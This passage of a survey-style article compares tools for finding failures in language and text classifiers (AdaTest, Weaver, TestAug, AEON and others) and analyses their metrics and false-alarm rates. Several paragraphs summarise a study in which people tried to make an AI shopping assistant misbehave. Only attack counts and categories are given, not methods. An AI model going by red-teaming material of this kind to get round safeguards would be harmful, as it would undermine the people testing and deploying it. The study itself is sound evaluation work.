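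Ribeiro and Lundberg also fine-tuned two RoBERTa models, one for duplicate questions and one for sentiment, on up to six topics that each model handled badly. The training cases came either from CheckList templates (50 per topic) or from several rounds of AdaTest (about 42 to 56 per topic). They then ran the public CheckList suites and counted a topic as fixed if its failure rate fell below 20%, and as broken if it rose above that.

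Before repair, the models failed 22 of 53 duplicate-question topics and 11 of 39 sentiment topics. AdaTest cases usually fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any. For duplicate questions, they fixed 11 topics in all. CheckList cases and cases from only the first round of AdaTest often broke other topics. The first-round result suggests that retesting mattered, not just more varied wording.

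PAWS is a set of question pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Accuracy on it was 44.4% before repair, 32.9% after repair with CheckList cases and 53.8% after repair with AdaTest cases. These results are stronger evidence than the topic counts because neither tool produced PAWS, but 53.8% is low for a choice between two answers. Accuracy on ordinary held-out questions fell from 91.9% to about 91% in both conditions.

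### Later comparisons

No independent team appears to have repeated either user study. Later experiments test parts of the original results, and two of the three most relevant share an author with the AdaTest paper.

Khani and Ribeiro checked whether repairs interfere with each other. They took pairs of topics that AdaTest had supposedly fixed and trained one model on the first topic and another on both. Then they labeled 50 cases about the first topic on which the two models disagreed. For one pair, adding the second topic broke 24 of these cases and fixed 2 with AdaTest's data, but broke 7 and fixed 5 with data from their own tool, CoDev. For another pair, AdaTest's data broke 18 cases and fixed 18, while CoDev's broke 9 and fixed 20.

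Because the researchers looked only at disagreements, these counts don't measure how often a repaired model fails overall. CoDev again had AdaTest's cases to build on. But the results weaken the claim that AdaTest repairs a model without adding new bugs. A CheckList suite can detect a broken behavior only if it tests that behavior, and some of the new failures here were on phrasings that no one had tested.

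It is also unclear how much of AdaTest's speed comes from adapting to earlier failures. Neither user study included a version in which GPT-3 wrote cases without using those failures. The image-testing study by Gao and colleagues had a closer baseline, which was the same search interface without the adaptive features. Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct bugs with it, and one did with the baseline. If adaptation also nearly doubled the number of failures found in text, more than half of the fivefold gain would come from having a language model write the cases. That is a rough guess, since the image tool searched for existing pictures and the models were different.

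Yang and colleagues provide the best outside evidence on the difference between speed and coverage. Twenty graduate students tested ChatGPT on stance detection, which means deciding whether a text supports or opposes something, such as feminism. Each student worked once with a reimplementation of AdaTest and once with the same tool plus suggestions about what to test. They found about 11 failures per session with either version, so the two would have tied on the measure used in the AdaTest studies. With the suggestions, however, the students identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing.

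Everyone in that experiment had AdaTest's suggestions, so the experiment can't confirm the fivefold gain over CheckList. It does show that people with these suggestions could still find failures in a stronger model than the original studies tested.

Suggestions may also help some people more than others. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people searched for failures in AI agents with and without help from an AI assistant. They said its suggestions were most useful when they had no direction of their own. One participant said that "in a limited time, I cannot think creatively enough" to write a prompt that would break the agent. For people who already had an idea, the suggestions could narrow the search to the kinds of attack the assistant proposed. AdaTest's participants all started with a topic and, in the expert study, four examples, so they had a direction before they saw any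 suggestions.

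## Helping people decide what to test

AdaTest generates new cases that resemble the ones a tester has kept, so the tester still chooses the subject. Someone who starts with negation will collect many failures involving negation. If they never consider that a classifier might mishandle statements about a person's criminal record, AdaTest is unlikely to suggest tests for this. It can propose names for new topics, but it models those on topics already in the tree.

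People's ideas about what to test depend on their knowledge, habits and surroundings. In a study by Rastogi and colleagues, one person testing a question-answering system wrote simple arithmetic questions because a children's math textbook was lying nearby. Another asked about the best restaurant in Seattle, the kind of question they usually typed into a search engine. Both topics revealed errors, but a tester who hadn't seen the textbook might have missed the arithmetic problem. Yang and colleagues give a similar example for toxicity detection, where a tester may check racism and paraphrasing but never think of misinformation.

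AdaTest++, by Rastogi and colleagues, gives testers more control over what the proposer model writes. Weaver, by Yang and colleagues, suggests subjects to them.

### Requests in plain language

In the original AdaTest, a tester can steer the proposer model only by choosing examples. AdaTest++ adds a text box for direct requests, such as "Write sentences about friendship". It also keeps a diagram of the topic tree on screen, with the number of passing and failing cases in each topic, so a tester can see which topics they have barely explored.

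AdaTest++ also adds a "Not Sure" label. AdaTest offers only "Pass" and "Fail", but people often change their minds about what counts as an error as they see more cases, so their early labels may contradict later ones. AdaTest++ moves every "Not Sure" case to a separate folder, where the tester can compare the cases and decide on a rule.

Writing good requests takes skill, so Rastogi and colleagues watched six experts write them while testing a sentiment classifier and thinking aloud. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. Sometimes they started from what they already knew about language models. One asked for a list of controversial topics from Reddit, and another remembered research on negation. At other times they started from a surprising result, as when the classifier labeled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" positive and one expert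 guessed that a cheerful first half could outweigh a sad second half.

The researchers turned these strategies into five prompt templates, which testers fill in and edit:

| Template | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Write a test that is [style] and refers to [subject] | Exploring one part of the task, such as stereotypes about religion |
| Write a test using the phrase [phrase] that is [style], such as [example] | Describing something that is easier to show than to explain |
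| Write a test using the template [sentence with a slot], such as [example] | Checking a guess about what causes a failure |
| Write tests similar to the selected tests | Following up a few chosen cases |
| Give a list of the different types of tests in [domain] | Finding new topics |

The template with a slot resembles a CheckList template, except that the slot can hold a description instead of a word list. One expert wanted sentences in which an employee gives their best effort, followed by "but" and a slightly negative remark. The proposer model can complete that sentence in many ways that a tester would never list.

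Only the last template prompts the proposer model to suggest a subject. With the other four, the tester still has to think of the religion, the phrase or the suspected cause.

### Six practitioners with AdaTest++

Rastogi and colleagues then gave AdaTest++ to six people from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers. Each worked alone for 30 minutes. Three looked for identity-based bias in Microsoft's sentiment service, starting from 13 ready-made topics such as age and body type. The other three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3, which was also the proposer model.

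| Average per person | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Failures saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Passing cases saved | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| "Not Sure" cases saved | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Topics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Share of failures written by the proposer model | 80% | 64% |

The paper reports 0.83 failures per minute, which appears to be half of the 1.67 cases that people saved per minute. The rates calculated from the failure counts are 0.92 for sentiment and 0.65 for question answering, or 0.79 on average.

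The shares of 80% and 64% show that people relied heavily on the proposer model, but not that the new features helped, because nobody used the original AdaTest for comparison. The five templates directly produced 37% of the failures in each task, but without them the participants might have found just as many by asking for cases similar to earlier ones.

The six people created 27 topics, ranging from "Catholic" to "Model cannot do Math". Only two overlapped, which is probably why the paper's abstract counts 26. Such a small overlap suggests that many more topics remained to be found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. If they catch fish twice and hardly any turn up in both catches, the lake must hold far more fish than they caught.

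The "Not Sure" cases exposed gaps in the definition of the task. The sentiment service gave a positive label to a sentence about a single mother working to support her children. The right label depends on whether "sentiment" means the writer's attitude or how pleasant the situation is, which the instructions did not specify. The question-answering task was even less clear, and people marked about 13% of their saved cases "Not Sure", against 3% for sentiment. One participant gave the bot two false products (18 for 2 times 8, and 27 for 3 times 8) and then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic, but the question was based on a false premise. A developer who sees a folder of such cases can decide what the system should do. If the testers had been forced to choose "Pass" or "Fail", each would have settled the question differently without anyone noticing.

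Plain-language requests also make it easy for people to ask for exactly what they expect to find. One participant requested sentences showing bias against Mormons, to test whether the sentiment service was biased against them. But a sentence that expresses bias may well be negative, so a negative label is weak evidence that the service is biased. The participant also needed neutral sentences about Mormons, the kind of contrast that HateCheck builds in. Two people who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the questions it answered correctly, so someone reading their topics later could not tell whether it failed most arithmetic questions or only a few.

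### Expanding a seed concept

Weaver starts from the task instead of from earlier failures. The tester enters a seed concept, such as "online toxicity", and a language model lists related concepts. To vary the list, Weaver queries the model about 25 kinds of relation taken from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. For online toxicity, these include its types, causes and consequences, the motives behind it, and the people who oppose it. The model lists "spreading misinformation", for example, as a way of being toxic online.

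Weaver then repeats the same questions for each answer, which produces a tree of about 500 concepts in half a minute. The prompts for deeper levels include each concept's relation to its parent, so that an ambiguous word keeps its intended meaning. The tester can expand any branch, add concepts by hand, and select the ones worth testing. AdaTest's suggestions then help the tester write the cases.

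Nobody wants to read 500 concepts, so Weaver initially shows ten. It treats the concepts as points in a network $G$ in which every pair is connected, and looks for a subset $G'$ of size $k$ that maximizes

$$w_E(G') + \alpha\, w_V(G').$$

Here $w_E$ is the sum of the distances between the embeddings of all pairs of concepts in the subset, which rewards diversity. The term $w_V$ is the sum of the concepts' relevance scores, and $\alpha$ sets how much relevance counts. Weaver estimates a concept's relevance from the likelihood GPT-2 assigns to the sentence "[concept] often occurs in the context of [seed]", with a higher likelihood meaning greater relevance.

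Checking every subset would take too long, so Weaver uses a greedy method called peeling. It gives each concept a weight equal to $\alpha$ times its relevance plus the sum of its distances to the other remaining concepts. It removes the concept with the lowest weight, recalculates the weights, and repeats until $k$ concepts are left.

Suppose the seed is "climate change", $k = 3$, $\alpha = 2$, and there are five candidates with invented scores. "Glass" is an answer a model might give when asked what climate change is made of. The distance between "rising sea levels" and "warmer oceans" is 0.2, and every other distance is between 0.7 and 0.9.

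| Concept | Relevance | Sum of distances, round 1 | Weight, round 1 | Sum of distances, round 2 | Weight, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising sea levels | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Warmer oceans | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 1.7 | **3.3** |
| Carbon taxes | 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Waste management | 0.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Glass | 0.1 | 3.4 | **3.6** | – | – |

"Glass" is removed first because it is irrelevant. "Warmer oceans" is removed next, although it is more relevant than "waste management", because it adds little beyond "rising sea levels". The remaining three concepts score 2.2 for distance and $2 \times 2.3 = 4.6$ for relevance, or 6.8 in total. Keeping "warmer oceans" instead of "waste management" would have given 6.6.

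If $\alpha$ were 0, glass would stay, since it is far from everything else. The best $\alpha$ also depends on $k$. Three concepts have three pairwise distances and ten have 45, so with a fixed $\alpha$, diversity counts for more as the list gets longer.

### What 90.6% recall measures

To check how complete these trees are, Yang and colleagues compared them with lists of concepts that people had already produced for four tasks.

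| Task | Concepts on the list | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful memes | 101 | 93.1% | 88.0% |
| Detecting pedestrians | 146 | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Stance on feminism | 145 | 86.9% | 84.0% |
| Stance on climate change | 185 | 91.4% | 76.0% |
| Average | 144 | 90.6% | 80.5% |

Recall is the share of concepts on the list that also appear in Weaver's tree. Precision is the share of links in the tree that make sense, based on 50 links per task that the researchers checked by hand.

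The concepts Weaver missed were either very specific, such as "old photo", or combinations, such as fossil fuel use in developing countries. A tester can often reach the specific ones by opening another branch. Missing the combinations matters more, because many failures depend on two things occurring together. For example, CheckList's worst sentiment failures combined a negation with an unusual position in the sentence.

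The main problem is the list, which for the two stance tasks consists of concepts that 20 graduate students came up with without Weaver. If the students missed a concept and the language model didn't suggest it either, the score doesn't drop. Language models learn from what people write, so the concepts that people think of easily are probably also easy for a model to generate.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 300 concepts really matter for stance on feminism. The students name 145, and Weaver covers 126 of them, which gives the reported 87%. If Weaver covers only 40% of the 155 that nobody named, its true recall is

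$$\frac{126 + 62}{300} \approx 63\%.$$

The real figure could be higher or lower. The experiment shows that Weaver can supply most of what a group of 20 people would think of, which is useful for a tester who works alone. It doesn't show that Weaver finds what everyone overlooks.

### More concepts but no more failures

Weaver supplied the added suggestions when the 20 graduate students tested ChatGPT's stance detection. In each session, the students spent 25 minutes testing and five minutes only picking concepts worth testing in the future. They identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver than without it, but found about 0.44 failures per minute with or without it.

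A longer list of concepts doesn't speed up finding failures, because someone still has to get suggestions, read them and judge the output. It helps only once the tester has run out of failures in the concepts they already had. Suppose a tester starts with eight concepts, and each would yield five failures without much trouble. Finding all 40 at 0.44 per minute would take about an hour and a half, so after 25 minutes the tester would have found only 11. With 57.6% more concepts, there would be about 63 failures to find, but the tester wouldn't notice the difference until much later.

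Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions people with Weaver would find more failures, while people without it would run out of concepts. This is plausible but untested, though it has some support from the study, where students without Weaver increasingly revisited old subjects.

The 57.6% figure probably overstates Weaver's benefit a little, because participants could select its suggestions with a click but had to type each concept when working without it. To measure diversity, the researchers sorted all the concepts participants chose into 41 groups for feminism and 46 for climate change. People with Weaver reached 47.7% more groups. However, the grouping relied on the same embedding distances that Weaver uses to suggest concepts that are far apart, so Weaver was likely to do well on this measure.

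Weaver also has biases. Participants who used it explored violence against women more often than those who didn't, but they rarely explored women in science and technology, a topic the other group often covered. Weaver's users may have followed its suggestions and neglected their own ideas.

Two practitioners who tried Weaver on their own products got better results once they had a precise seed. For one, who was developing a tool that explains code, the seed "challenges for summarizing a code script" produced generic suggestions. The practitioner then realized that the tool was mainly for novices working with data visualization, and a seed that included this worked much better. The other, whose system turned transcripts into instructions, discovered that the system always kept the steps in the order of the transcript, even when the speaker had taken a detour. These cases are encouraging,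 but the researchers spent about three hours with each practitioner and helped them choose seeds.

### Failures per minute across studies

Rastogi and colleagues compare their rate of 0.83 failures per minute with 0.2–0.5 for CheckList and 0.6–2 for AdaTest. Both ranges probably come from AdaTest's expert study, since CheckList's own study counted bugs instead of individual failures. The table adds Weaver and a more recent study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, in which 71 students tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave. The rates for that study are calculated from 51 successful attempts with AI help and 11 without, in 12 minutes per person.

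| Tool | Failures per minute | Target model | Minutes | What testers started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | 0.2–0.5 | Microsoft's sentiment service, GPT-2 | 8 | A topic and four passing cases |
| AdaTest | 0.6–2 | The same | 8 | The same |
| AdaTest++ | 0.83 | Microsoft's sentiment service, GPT-3 | 30 | 13 broad topics, or two example failures |
| AdaTest, reimplemented | 0.44 | ChatGPT | 25 | The task |
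| Weaver | 0.44 | ChatGPT | 25 | The task and suggested concepts |
| AI-assisted testing of a shopping assistant | 0.06 | Gemini 2.5 | 12 | A list of failure types and AI suggestions |
| The same without assistance | 0.01 | Gemini 2.5 | 12 | A list of failure types |

Ranking the tools by this column would be a mistake, because AdaTest's rate is 0.6–2 in one study and 0.44 in the other. The method is nearly the same in both, so most of the difference must come from the setting.

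A weaker target model gives testers more failures to find. Participants in AdaTest's expert study also didn't have to choose a topic, while AdaTest++ and Weaver users spent part of their sessions choosing one. The students who tested the shopping assistant had to write a report on every conversation, which left less time for finding failures.

The studies also counted failures differently. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid cases and near-duplicates before they compared AdaTest with CheckList. In the studies of AdaTest++, Weaver and the shopping assistant, participants decided for themselves what was a failure. In the shopping assistant study, an AI tool had usually suggested a verdict before the student gave one, which may have raised the count.

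Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems. They support the conclusions that AdaTest is faster than CheckList on a given topic and that Weaver doesn't change AdaTest's speed in the first 25 minutes. No study has compared AdaTest++ with AdaTest, and the table can't substitute for that comparison.

### Suggestions in later tools

In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) found a pattern like Weaver's when 24 people tested an image generator. With AI suggestions, participants tried more prompts and checked the images against more criteria, but they bookmarked fewer findings per prompt (0.8–0.9 instead of 1.2). They may have been too busy exploring to record what they saw. Everyone also used the plainest version of the tool first, so they had already found the obvious things before the suggestions appeared. Several participants said the suggestions became repetitive.

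Suggestions may broaden one person's search more than a group's. When testing the shopping assistant, students used an average of 3.3 kinds of attack each with AI help and 2.5 without it. But as a group, the 71 students tried every kind in both conditions. The main change was in how many students tried each kind, which rose from a median of 10 to 21.5 with AI help. A lone developer therefore has more to gain from such a tool than a company with dozens of testers. But the study used only 12 broad kinds of attack, so it could not detect new ideas within a kind.

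Another approach is to show testers which regions of a data set are sparse. *Exploring Empty Spaces* (2024) presents Amplio, a tool that does this and helps testers write examples to fill those regions. Eighteen people used it to add 1,218 sentences to a public data set, and they mostly filled different gaps from one another. A gap in a data set isn't necessarily a weakness in a model, though, so someone still has to run the model on the new examples.

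Automated searches can also favor diverse inputs. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compared such a search with one that does not favor them, on five systems that included in-car assistants. Both found failures at similar rates, but the diverse search generally found a wider range of them. As with Weaver, seeking variety did not slow the discovery of failures, and counting failures alone would not have shown the benefit.

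### Measuring what a test suite covers

Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute. A language model has no lines of code that correspond to negation or fairness, so a tester needs a different list to measure coverage against.

The list can come from the instructions for a task. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, developed such a measure for programs that a language model writes from a description. They split the description into separate requirements. For each test and each requirement, they make the model pay more attention to that requirement and check whether it then finds the test less surprising. Test $T$ covers requirement $R_i$ if

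$$H(T \mid R, \text{attention on } R_i) - H(T \mid R) < \tau,$$

where $R$ is the full set of requirements, $H$ measures the model's surprise, and $\tau$ is a threshold at or below zero. The coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

One example from Tambon and colleagues is a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$ and must return −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. A faulty program might leave out the −1 rule. Ordinary tests would execute every line of that program, giving 100% code coverage, but miss the fault. Measuring coverage of the description would reveal that no test checks the rule. When Tambon and colleagues used their measure to guide test writing, the tests found 49% and 57% of the faults on two benchmarks, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code coverage.

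The same idea could work for a prompt that tells a language model how to answer customers, but it can only find missing tests for requirements that someone wrote down. If a travel prompt doesn't mention weather warnings, a test suite could cover every sentence of the prompt and never check for them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied requirements that developers leave out. They collected 60 plausible ones for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and tested whether models met them without being told. In 41.1% of cases, a model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travelers about the weather, this happened in 22.9% of cases.

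Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, take their list from inside a model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. If $a_c$ is the total activity of concept $c$ over a benchmark and $K$ is the number of concepts, the coverage of $c$ is

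$$\frac{a_c}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} a_{c'}}.$$

A score of 1 means the benchmark covers the concept as much as it covers the average concept. In a set of ten well-known benchmarks, English football was among the most covered subjects, and 314 concepts were missing entirely. The least covered concepts included keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play, which matters for a chatbot. But many concepts have nothing to do with a given benchmark, so a low score doesn't always indicate a gap. The method also can't detect the absence of a concept that the autoencoder never learned.

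A simpler record is the number of attempts. The dashboard built for the shopping-assistant study shows how often people tested each kind of failure, including the attempts that didn't cause one. Without those counts, a category with 50 unsuccessful attempts looks the same as one that nobody tested.

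## Whether a generated test case is correct

A count of failures means little until someone has checked that the failures are real. AdaTest leaves that check to the user, but a program that generates thousands of cases needs another way to separate correct cases from incorrect ones, because nobody can read them all.

### Three causes of an apparent failure

A case looks like a failure when the target model's answer doesn't meet the expectation. The model may be wrong, the expectation may be wrong, or the input may be so unnatural or ambiguous that no answer is clearly right. To find out which, a tester can ask several people to label the input without showing them either answer.

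Huang, He and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *AEON* on test cases that programs had generated by changing words in existing texts. The first example below comes from the AdaTest user study, and the second and third come from *AEON*.

| People's answer | Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected label | The model is wrong | "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model labels positive | Repair the model |
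| The model's label | The expectation is wrong | "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork", labeled negative because the original said "frustrating" | Correct the label |
| No clear answer | The input is unnatural or ambiguous | "is a relationship that is costly of our respect" | Rewrite the input, delete it, or decide what the model should do |

When there are more than two labels, people may also choose one that matches neither the model nor the expectation. Then both are wrong.

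### Why false alarms collect at the top of the list

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 statements that should all be negative, but 100 of them are positive. The target model chooses between the two labels and is right 95% of the time. It labels 45 of the 900 negative statements positive, and those are real failures. It also correctly labels 95 of the 100 positive statements positive, but these look like failures because their expected label is negative. So 95 of the 140 apparent failures (68%) are false alarms, although only 10% of the statements had the wrong expected label.

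Sorting by failure score makes this worse, because models are usually more confident when they are right. Suppose the target model gives its answer a probability above 0.9 in 80% of the cases it gets right and 40% of the cases it gets wrong. The top of the list then contains 76 false alarms and 18 real failures. The table repeats the calculation for other target models.

| Target model's accuracy | Real failures | False alarms | False alarms among all apparent failures | False alarms among scores above 0.9 |
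|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 270 | 70 | 21% | 34% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 45 | 95 | 68% | 81% |
| 99% | 9 | 99 | 92% | 96% |

If $u$ is the share of cases with a wrong label and $a$ is the target model's accuracy, the share of false alarms among all apparent failures is

$$\frac{u\,a}{u\,a + (1-u)(1-a)}.$$

This equals one half when $u = 1 - a$. So with two labels, most apparent failures are real only if the test cases have a lower error rate than the model. A tester can estimate $u$ by checking a random sample of the whole batch. Checking only the top of the list makes the labels look much worse than they are.

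### False alarms in existing generators

Huang and colleagues examined four methods that change words in a labeled text and keep its label. One, CheckList, makes mild changes such as contractions and swapped names. The other three are adversarial attacks, which search for a change that flips a model's prediction.

The researchers applied each method to 400 texts from each of five data sets, which gave 8,000 cases. BERT models appeared to fail 3,262 of them. Three people per question labeled a random sample of 500 apparent failures and rated how natural each text was and how well it kept the original meaning. In 44% of the sample, the majority label differed from the inherited one. The meaning had changed in 71%, 57% were unnatural, and 15% had neither of these problems.

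The paper describes the 44% as a share of all generated cases, but the sample contained only apparent failures. The share among all 8,000 cases is probably lower, because a decent model passes most correctly labeled cases. The paper also says that only 1,435 cases triggered real errors, but that number is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimate for false alarms. The estimate for real errors would be about 1,827.

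The adversarial attacks probably caused most of the false alarms. If a classifier is good, the easiest way to flip its prediction is often to reverse the meaning of the sentence.

### How AEON scores a case

AEON gives each test case one score for how well it preserves the original text's meaning and another for naturalness. Comparing the embeddings of the full original and generated texts would miss many bad changes, because one new word hardly affects the embedding of a long sentence. Comparing only the replaced word and the new one also works poorly, because opposites can have similar embeddings. BERT's embeddings of "accept" and "reject", for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.846.

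AEON therefore compares the changed word together with two words on each side. In a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged", one generator replaced "charged" with "indicted". The two are synonyms in a courtroom, but the words around them show that this sentence is about a battery. The score for meaning is

$$\text{Sim} = 0.1\,p_{\min} + 0.2\,p_{\text{avg}} + 0.7\,t,$$

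where $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\text{avg}}$ are the lowest and the average similarity of these short passages, and $t$ is the similarity of the whole texts. Suppose a review has one changed word, with $t = 0.97$ and a passage similarity of 0.60. The score is $0.18 + 0.679 = 0.859$. AEON's cutoff for sentiment analysis is 0.87, so it rejects the case, although the whole texts look almost identical.

To score naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and has BERT estimate the probability of that word from the rest of the sentence. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average, so one very unlikely word can give a whole sentence a low score.

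The two scores catch different problems. One generator changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece" and kept the label "positive". The new sentence reads smoothly and scored 0.22 for naturalness, just above the cutoff of 0.21. It scored only 0.58 for meaning, so AEON rejected it.

AEON's scores match human judgments moderately well. AEON scores a case that preserves the meaning above one that doesn't about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For naturalness, the figure is 63%. Huang and colleagues also report correlations with human ratings of 0.92 for meaning and 0.82 for naturalness. Correlations this high are hard to reconcile with the other figures if they were calculated on individual cases, so the researchers may have averaged over groups of cases first.

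Filtering with AEON reduced false alarms from 44% to 26.2% of apparent failures. This saves testers work, but about a quarter of the remaining apparent failures are still false. These percentages also don't show how many real failures the filter removed.

Wrong labels can also harm retraining that is meant to fix a model. When the researchers retrained a film-review classifier with randomly chosen generated cases, its accuracy and robustness soon fell as they added more. The classifier did better with the cases AEON ranked highest than with random ones at every amount they tried.

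An edit that changes a text's meaning can preserve its label for one task but not for another. Replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" leaves the sentiment positive, but it changes the answer if the task is to decide whether the sentence contradicts "I went out for the movie". AEON accounts for this only roughly, by using a different cutoff for each task. It also needs an original text for comparison, so it can't check the meaning of a case that a language model writes from scratch.

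### TestAug: GPT-3 with a trained filter

Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *TestAug*, used GPT-3 to extend existing template suites. The process has four steps:

1. The prompt gives a description of the test, such as "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word", and three example sentences from the existing suite.
2. GPT-3 continues the list. Given "No one appreciates that airline", it might write "No one appreciates that air traffic controller".
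3. A filter removes invalid cases. To build it, two of the researchers labeled 30–50 outputs for each test. If nearly all were valid, they used no filter. Otherwise, they collected at least 100 valid and 100 invalid outputs and trained a RoBERTa classifier to tell them apart.
4. TestAug turns the remaining sentences into templates. "Appreciates" came from a slot in the original template, so it becomes a slot again, and the new template is "No one [positive verb] that air traffic controller".

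The share of valid outputs varied greatly between tests, as this selection shows.

| Task | Test | Valid before filtering | Filter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Negative question answered "yes" | 100% | no filter |
| Sentiment | Negated positive word | 91.0% | no filter |
| Sentiment | The same, with neutral words in between | 65.3% | 91.5% |
| Duplicate questions | Current job and previous job | 100% | no filter |
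| Duplicate questions | "More" with an adjective, "less" with its antonym | 51.1% | 92.0% |
| Duplicate questions | Active and passive, with the roles swapped | 47.1% | 93.0% |

For tests of whether one sentence follows from another, 83–98% of the outputs were valid. GPT-3 had particular trouble with some of the tests that older classifiers failed most often in CheckList, such as those with active and passive sentences. A proposer model may therefore be least reliable where its test cases would be most useful.

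The filters were right 87–98% of the time. If the filter for the last test in the table is equally accurate on valid and invalid cases, about 8% of the cases that pass it would still be invalid. For a target model with 95% accuracy, 62% of the apparent failures would then be false. The last step turns sentences into templates, so it can copy an invalid sentence many times. Xing and colleagues later found inconsistent labels in TestAug's cases, despite the paper's claim that the filter guarantees correctness.

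TestAug generated 3,275 new sentiment sentences from 292, and 1,441 new templates from 29. Yang and colleagues conclude that it saves at least 98% of the manual work. But this figure is only the share of templates that people didn't write, and it excludes labeling. Fifteen of the sentiment and duplicate-question tests needed a filter. If each filter took 200 labeled outputs, as the procedure suggests, that adds 3,000 labels. The labeling may still be worthwhile, because a trained filter can check any number of further cases for the same test.

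The researchers argue that raw failure rates aren't comparable between suites, so to compare how many bugs the suites find, they fine-tuned a model on each one and tested it on cases drawn from both. BERT failed 36.0% of the duplicate-question cases before fine-tuning, 6.2% after training on CheckList's cases and 0.5% after training on TestAug's. For sentiment, the failure rates after fine-tuning were much closer, at 9.0% with CheckList's cases and 8.3% with TestAug's.

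The results favored TestAug for all ten models, but they are indirect evidence about bugs. Some of the test cases came from TestAug itself, so training on similar ones was bound to help. A model trained on consistently wrong labels would also pass new cases that were mislabeled in the same way.

### Rules in place of template writers

*Automated Testing Linguistic Capabilities of NLP Models* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ALiCT, which starts from sentences that people have already labeled. A person writes a formal rule for each capability. One part selects suitable sentences from a data set, and another changes them. For negation at the end of a sentence, the rule selects negative film reviews and adds words around them. "The movie was bad" becomes "I thought that the movie was bad but it wasn't", and the expected label becomes positive or neutral.

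ALiCT then makes the sentences more varied. It compares their grammatical structure with that of a large collection of parsed sentences, finds places where another word could go, and has BERT suggest words. It keeps a word only if it is the right part of speech, has neutral sentiment, and the sentence still satisfies the rule. For example, "Or both." becomes "Or both ways."

Writing a rule took less than three minutes, but the researchers could borrow patterns from the CheckList and HateCheck templates. Someone testing a new capability still has to work out what the rule should be.

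Eight graduate students per task rated about 380 generated sentences and a longer version of each. Their labels matched ALiCT's for 86% of the sentiment cases and 81–82% of the hate speech cases. If the students were right, a perfect model would fail about 14% of the sentiment cases.

The researchers examined the 53 original sentiment sentences on which the labels differed. They attribute 30 of the disagreements to ambiguous phrases in the film-review data, though one of these, "The movie is so thoughtlessly assembled", which the data set labels positive, looks more like a mistake than an ambiguity. Ten sentences were too long to judge easily because the rule had joined two long reviews, and four were ungrammatical.

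An average can also hide a test whose labels are mostly wrong. One CheckList test puts neutral words between a negation and the praise it negates ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"). ALiCT's rule for this test puts "I wouldn't say" before a neutral review, then adds a comma and a positive review, which could produce "I wouldn't say the story begins in Paris, this is a wonderful film". The negation doesn't apply to the praise there, so the sentence is positive, but the test labels it negative. GPT-3.5 failed 96.9% of ALiCT's cases for this test and 39.1% of CheckList's. Wrong labels probably explain much of that gap, although Lee and colleagues take such differences as evidence that ALiCT finds more errors.

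### AutoTestForge: a vote among classifiers

AutoTestForge, by Xing and colleagues, uses a language model to write the templates, word lists and labels. The model is also prompted to score its own templates for fluency and return only those that score at least 9.5 out of 10.

To check the labels, AutoTestForge runs five existing classifiers on every case:

- If all five agree with the label, it drops the case as too easy.
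- If three or four agree, it keeps the case.
- If two or fewer agree, GPT-3.5 rewrites the case.

Next, AutoTestForge varies the cases with synonyms, typos, personal attributes and adversarial attacks. It then holds a second vote and again drops the cases whose label all five classifiers predict. This time it keeps all the others without rewriting any, including those whose label none of the five predicts.

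This second vote raises the share of mislabeled cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases have the wrong label, and each classifier is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five are right on $0.95^5 = 77\%$ of the 900 correctly labeled cases, so the vote removes those and leaves about 204. Nearly all of the 100 mislabeled cases remain, and their share rises from 10% to 33%. Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, which would leave even fewer correctly labeled cases.

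For each task, two of the five voters are also among the four models that the researchers tested. Some cases are in the suite only because one of these two models disagreed with the label, and the same disagreement then counts as a failure. That raises the model's measured error rate even if the model hasn't become worse.

AutoTestForge reports an average failure rate of 30.9% for sentiment models, compared with 16.0% for CheckList and 17.8% for TestAug. With human-written templates, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 2.2% to 37.4% after AutoTestForge expanded the cases. Some of this increase surely reflects real weaknesses, since typos and attacks confuse models. But the researchers warn that swapping words can turn "a delicious food" into "an acceptable food", and they don't report having people check the labels.

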